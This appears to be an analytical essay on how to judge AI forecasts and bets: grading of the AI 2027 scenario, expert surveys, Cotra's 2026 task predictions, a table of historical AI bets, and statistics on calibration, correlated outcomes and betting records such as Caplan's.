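Individual grades can depend on similar choices. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. This length, called the AI's time horizon, is expressed as the time a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace in the graph that came with *AI 2027*. But that graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

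The story also had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% when it was written. By its authors' count, the best score by then was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the way from 72% to 85%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an assessment by someone else, credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in September and calls the prediction remarkably close. AI Digest's best figure for the whole year was 80.9%, so the 82% probably comes from a more generous test set-up.

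OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the story. The worst grades were for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of the story, which put reality behind the story from the first month. In a comment under the post, it concedes that this grade is arguably too harsh.

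The authors judge most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these are easier to meet than numerical ones. The story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors put the real lead at zero to two months. A reader asked how they could grade this prediction without saying which company was ahead.

In its second grading, in August 2026, AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the story's and used 75% as a working figure. The ten-point rise since the first grading doesn't show that AI had sped up by that much, because the project had changed what it graded. It had removed the old benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and some predictions about computing, and had begun to grade public and internal uplift separately. The biggest numerical miss was public concern about AI, which stayed flat in the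 survey the project had chosen. China also departed from the story, in which the government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority by mid-2026.

Grading a scenario on its pace is also odd, because nobody expected every detail to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors accepted a less likely story in exchange for specific detail, and that its overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that could take over programming was 2030. If progress continues at 75% of the story's pace, a slightly weaker milestone arrives in mid-2027. AI progress could therefore be slower than the scenario but still faster than Lifland expected.

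### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, and compares them with superforecasters and the public. The panel's questions include scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, and METR's time horizons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what each group expected in spring 2026, when the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours:

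| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which an 8-hour horizon is as likely as not | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, but they now expect the 8-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts. The experts' two answers imply different rates of progress. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months. At that rate AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median is 2030, which implies doubling only every two and a half to three years. Some may have good reasons to expect a sudden slowdown, but it seems more likely that many people based their first answer on the trend and gave a cautious answer to the second question. METR added a new Anthropic model, Mythos,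 to its results on May 8, towards the end of the survey, so some people may have answered with newer evidence than others.

AI Digest ran its survey again in January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Cotra also made new predictions that month, and now expected the three companies' annualized revenue to reach $110 billion by December. Her median forecast for the longest METR horizon at 50% success was 24 hours, but by early March that already looked too low to her.

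She added ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five that she put at about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored them as of August 13:

| Field | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | Not done |
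| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute video | Close | A film of festival standard, over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An original game as good as her favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal, from scratch | Ambiguous |

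Several systems got full marks at the olympiad in July. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics in the prediction about the journal paper, and felt that AI had met it in spirit. Readers doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper itself.

Cotra estimates that AI is reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. The count doesn't clearly support this. If AI had been equally likely to complete each task in any month, her probabilities would imply about three of the easier tasks and between zero and one of the harder ones completed by mid-August, which is roughly what happened. She may still be right, because AI improves during the year, so more of the successes should come late. But several of the verdicts are matters of opinion. She relied heavily on two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help score the tasks, and they gave different answers about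 the birthday party. She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

She gave much lower chances to more extreme events in 2026, ranging from 10% for AI that could do nearly all of the technical work at the leading AI company to 0.5% for an AI that permanently escapes human control. One year's outcomes provide little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. A forecaster who gave the first event a 1% chance would outscore her by only 0.14 bits if it doesn't happen, while she would outscore that forecaster by 3.3 bits if it does.

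## What a record of bets can show about calibration

Cotra attached a probability to every task, so anyone can score her forecasts. Most bettors leave behind only the odds and the name of the winner. These are the best-documented AI bets that have ended, either because the outcome was clear or because one side conceded:

| Made | Subject | Faster side | Slower side | Odds | Deadline | Outcome clear | Winner |
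|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Chess match | McCarthy and three others | Levy | Even | August 1978 | 1978 | Slower |
| 1978 | Chess match | McCracken | Levy | Unclear | About 1983 | About 1983 | Slower |
| 1997 | Go match | Cook | Tromp | Even | End of 2010 | December 2010 | Slower |
| 2016 | Driverless taxis in ten US cities | Christiano | About a dozen people | Even | July 2023 | By July 2023 | Slower |
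| 2022 | Olympiad gold | Yudkowsky | Christiano | 16% against 8% | End of 2025 | July 2025 | Faster |
| 2022 | Two of seven milestones | Tomás B. | Barnett and Besiroglu | Even | January 2026 | Conceded in 2023 | Faster |
| 2022 | The same milestones | Helm-Burger | Barnett and Besiroglu | 3 to 1 in the slower side's favour | January 2030 | Conceded in 2023 | Faster |
| 2022 | Five pictures | Alexander | Vitor | Even | June 2025 | June 2025 | Faster |
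| 2023 | Olympiad gold | azsantosk | Vassar | Even | "By 2026" | July 2025 | Faster |

People who bet on slower AI progress won all the bets from 2016 and earlier, while those who bet on faster progress won all the later ones. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded the longer of their two bets at least six years before its deadline.

Early results like that one can make the faster side look better than it is. Suppose people made 100 bets in 2022 with a deadline in 2030, and the faster side will win half of them, spread evenly over the eight years. By 2026 the record would show 25 wins for the faster side and none for the slower side. Counting only bets whose deadlines have passed avoids this problem, and most of the pattern remains. Of the five bets from 2022 and 2023, only the one that ran to 2030 is clearly still short of its deadline. By the same rule, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, which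 runs to the end of 2033, doesn't count for either side yet.

The table is far from complete, though. It includes only bets that someone wrote about publicly, and it isn't based on a systematic search for bets from 2023 to 2026 that the side expecting faster progress lost. The absence of such bets from the table is weak evidence that there were none.

### Driverless cars

Christiano's bets on self-driving taxis are the clearest recent defeat for the side that expected faster progress. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the taxis would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), he reports losing them and gives his probabilities, which most bettors don't. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017 and under 50% by 2018.

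Christiano had spent 10 to 20 hours on the subject. The three people he asked who worked on self-driving cars thought even 50% was crazy. He now thinks he should have said 30–40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%. One outcome can't confirm that judgment. Under the log score, someone who said 10% beat him by about 1.2 bits, slightly more than his later loss to Yudkowsky on the olympiad. He was too optimistic about cars and too pessimistic about mathematics, which fits his impression in 2023 that he missed about equally often in both directions.

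Only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly met his standard by the deadline. One reader listed eight cities where Cruise, a rival company, was operating or seemed to be planning a service. Another replied that Cruise's San Francisco service had a waiting list and, for many users, covered only half the city between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Announced launches would also have been a poor basis for settling the bet. By the following January, authorities had ordered some driverless taxis off the streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). A year later, Brooks (2025) noted Cruise's demise.

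John Carmack, a programmer best known for the game *Doom*, and Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of Stack Overflow, have an open bet on self-driving cars. Under the terms in Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if fully autonomous cars are commercially available to passengers in any of the ten largest US cities by January 1, 2030. The loser gives $10,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. The cars must meet level 5 of an engineering standard, which the terms describe as handling every driving task in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. A taxi that stays within a mapped area or stops running in heavy snow would probably not qualify, so Carmack could lose even if driverless taxis were common in all ten cities.

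People on the faster side have also made dated claims without betting on them. In 2019 Elon Musk said that the following year Tesla would have a million cars on the road so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention", according to Brooks in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. That didn't happen. Musk also predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger judged to be wrong. Marcus quotes him as adding that the total amount of "sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans within five years. Marcus said he didn't understand that prediction, and it's hard to see what would settle it.

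The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a better record from the sceptical side. He published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and other technology on January 1, 2018, and reviews them every New Year. He keeps the original wording and updates only his comments on what has happened since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what he nearly got wrong.

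He is less careful outside the tables. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times quoted his warning that there "may be yet another AI winter" (a collapse in funding and interest) coming soon. Revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI then rose almost fivefold in 2025. The warning looks wrong, but nobody can score it as a miss because he said "may" and gave no date.

The bets on cars suggest that the kind of task may explain which side won as well as the date does. Since 2021, the side betting on faster progress has won only on mathematics, exams or pictures. It won Barnett and Besiroglu's bet even though neither of the physical milestones was met.

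### How disagreements become bets

People bet only when they disagree. If Ana and Ben both give 5% to something that then happens, they were equally wrong, but no betting record will show it. In 2021 nearly all forecasters expected slow progress on the MATH benchmark, so anyone who wanted to bet on slow progress would have struggled to find an opponent.

When Ana and Ben disagree, each looks for the question on which the other seems most wrong. Suppose they compare answers to 20 questions. They are equally good forecasters, and their answers typically miss the true chance by about 10 points in either direction. Ana wants to bet on the question where her number is furthest above Ben's. On average that gap will be about 26 points, with her number about 13 points too high and his about 13 points too low. Both would do well to move their numbers closer together before betting, as Christiano did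 when he went from 1% to 8% on the olympiad.

zeshen (2026), a LessWrong user, searched deBoer's 17 conditions for a normal economy in the same way, and sided with deBoer on all but the one about occupations losing half their jobs. A bet between them would have been about that one condition, and would have shown little about which of them understood the economy better.

A disagreement also enters the record only if two people are willing to bet on it. Yudkowsky made his end-of-the-world bet with Caplan in 2017, and Caplan says nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until 2026, despite Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples". The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* that a willing opponent may know something you don't, and that the public hears about only some bets.

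Winners have more reason than losers to publicise a bet. This makes individual bettors' records look better than they are, though it needn't favour the faster side, since the slower side can publicise its wins too. The table may be less affected than most because Barnett and Christiano both wrote about their losses. The writer of the blog Nintil keeps a fuller and messier record, *A list of all my bets*. Four of its seven bets have ended: he won one, lost one, dropped one because the claim was too vague, and marked one as unclear.

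The unclear bet was about AI. In 2017 he bet Miles Brundage $100 that no program would beat professional players of the video game *StarCraft* in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals that year, but it may have won by entering commands faster than a person could. The bettors had assumed a fair match but hadn't written that down. Brundage, who had bet on faster progress, won on the literal wording, but the list doesn't record it as a win for him.

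Finally, many of the results have the same cause. The dozen bets on driverless taxis would have gone down as about twelve wins for Christiano if the technology had spread faster, and they would still have been evidence about roughly one event. The olympiad of July 2025 decided two of the faster side's five wins and supplied one of the two milestones that justified the concessions in two others. If $n$ results all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

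$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, five bets are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of bets could be worth more than two.

### How many questions it takes

Even without these problems, a handful of questions can't distinguish between two forecasters with similar views. Suppose that AI has a 16% chance of reaching each of many milestones, and that one forecaster always says 16% while another always says 8%. These are Yudkowsky's and Christiano's numbers for the olympiad, with Yudkowsky's assumed to be exactly right. On average, the better forecaster gains

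$$0.16\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}+0.84\log_2\frac{0.84}{0.92}\approx 0.05$$

bits per question. Someone who starts out trusting both equally doubles the odds for each bit, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. At 0.05 bits each, that requires about 87 independent questions.

In a typical run of 87 questions, AI would reach about 14 of the milestones. The forecaster who says 16% gains one bit on the other forecaster for each of those and loses about 0.13 bits for each of the other 73, and so finishes 4.4 bits ahead. But there is about a one in six chance that AI reaches ten or fewer, in which case the worse forecaster comes out ahead by luck.

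Telling two forecasters apart takes far fewer questions when they disagree more. If the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who says so scores on average almost 0.9 bits per question better than one who says 8%, so five questions are enough. Christiano and Yudkowsky searched for such disagreements and had trouble finding any that they could settle before the end of the world.

It is easier to write many questions than to make them independent. If questions about AI have a correlation of only 0.05 with one another, then by the formula above, any number of them provides no more evidence than 20 independent questions. Adding questions about other subjects would help, but the record would then partly test knowledge of hydrogen prices or elections.

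### Who can claim a track record

Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, argued that Yudkowsky talked as if he had a strong forecasting record when he had hardly any record. To earn a strong record, Jotto999 wrote, people have to publish forecasts in advance, give probabilities, word the forecasts clearly enough that others agree on how they turned out, and make enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

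Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus's forecasters for changing their AGI dates in "excruciatingly predictable" directions, but he hadn't entered his own forecast for comparison. He said he didn't name years partly because he feared that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions", and partly because he thought AGI timelines were bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who regularly tells people they are doomed isn't sparing their feelings.

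Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, thought the accusation was exaggerated. He replied to Jotto999 that Yudkowsky was claiming better judgement about AI, not a better record. Jotto999 then changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post. Kokotajlo said he also considered his own AGI forecasts better than Metaculus's, but he agreed that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. Most of the questions that could prove him right wouldn't resolve for years.

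He also thought Yudkowsky had been right about the incident behind one of the jokes. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI had moved sharply after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could handle both language and games. Kokotajlo said that Gato only combined published methods, so forecasters should have changed their dates before the announcement. One of those forecasters, David Johnston, said he had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. The shift was therefore partly a reasonable response to the question's wording, not just a slow reaction to AI progress.

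The replies then turned to an old debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson about whether a small group could build an AI that rapidly took over the world. Zack M. Davis noted that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common knowledge, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models have clearly proved that wrong. Christiano agreed Yudkowsky had better predicted how soon AI would matter. But he thought Yudkowsky's picture of a tiny team taking over the world looked even less plausible than before, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

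The LessWrong user habryka answered that small teams had built some of OpenAI's best models and would probably keep doing so. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted that one number as evidence against his view. A long exchange about who had won the original debate had settled very little. Christiano had said during that exchange that it mostly showed why people should make actual predictions.

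Jotto999's standard is right for anyone who claims to be well calibrated, but it is too strict as a rule for what counts as evidence. Hanson's prediction about CYC had no probability attached, yet it was clear enough to be judged wrong. Very few people meet the standard. A later reviewer of the post thought it focused too much on Yudkowsky, since hardly anyone on LessWrong has a substantial record. Yudkowsky has since gained one bit on the olympiad, but his record is still far short of 87 questions.

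### Caplan's winning streak

Jotto999 named Bryan Caplan as someone people should be afraid to bet against. Caplan had won all 20 of his settled bets by January 2020, and all 23 by 2023. On Econlib, he compared a single bet to a tennis match, which the worse player might win by luck, and a betting record to a tennis ranking. He said someone with a record like his "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment".

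Few of the 23 bets were as uncertain as a coin toss. If all of them had been, the chance of winning every one would have been about one in eight million. The economist Scott Sumner, also writing on Econlib, looked through the first 20 and thought he himself would have won about 16, because Caplan had usually taken the more sensible side. Sumner still called the record extraordinary, since someone with an 80% chance on each bet would win 20 in a row only about 1% of the time. Someone with a 97% chance on each bet would have about an even chance of winning all 23.

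Caplan's own explanation makes a high figure plausible. In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, he says that he starts from long-run averages, treats the latest news as a distraction, and rushes to bet when he sees someone treating hyperbole as literal truth. He therefore bets against people he has chosen because they seem to be exaggerating, an objection Richard Hanania raised in the comments on Sumner's post. Another commenter noted that drafting the terms also helps Caplan, because pundits retreat to a weaker claim when they have to specify dates and numbers, as his opponent on the European Union did.

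Yudkowsky thought such objections could go too far. In the comments on a post by Caplan (2017), he told readers to "beware of being too smart to see the bloody obvious", which was that Caplan wins a lot of bets and that this means something important. The record does show that Caplan can find people who are wrong and get them to agree to terms, and Gelman thinks his skill is in choosing which bets to take. But calibration is a different skill, and it requires him to say how likely he is to win. If he had given himself an 80% chance each time, he should have won about 18 of the 23 bets, and winning all of them would suggest that he was underconfident.

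A bettor can have a high win rate and still lose money. In 2007 Caplan staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not become the next US president. He needed to be more than 99.5% sure for that to be a good bet. Someone who made 100 such bets and won 99 would lose $101 overall. Conversely, Tyler Cowen lost a bet with Caplan on whether US unemployment would fall below 5%, but that is little evidence that he was wrong to make it. A reader of Caplan (2016) pointed out that Cowen needed only a 9% chance of winning to justify his side.

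A fairer test of Caplan's judgement would compare each bet with an independent forecast from the day he made it. If outsiders already gave him a 95% chance, winning at even odds mainly shows that his opponent was careless. Metaculus has made this comparison possible for some of his later bets by turning them into forecasting questions.

Caplan's perfect record also leaves out bets that are still open. Readers of Bet On It expect him to lose a bet on global temperatures, and one thinks he should concede now. Another reader, commenting on GPT-4's first A, treated the exam bet with Barnett as already lost. If both readers are right, his record will be about 23 wins and two losses, which would still be very good.

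The exam bet is a bigger problem for Caplan's method than for his win rate. He had won bets on unemployment and inflation by assuming that the future would resemble the past, and he applied the same rule to AI in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 got its first A. Someone choosing a side that January would probably have done better to ignore his record and look at how quickly language models were improving.
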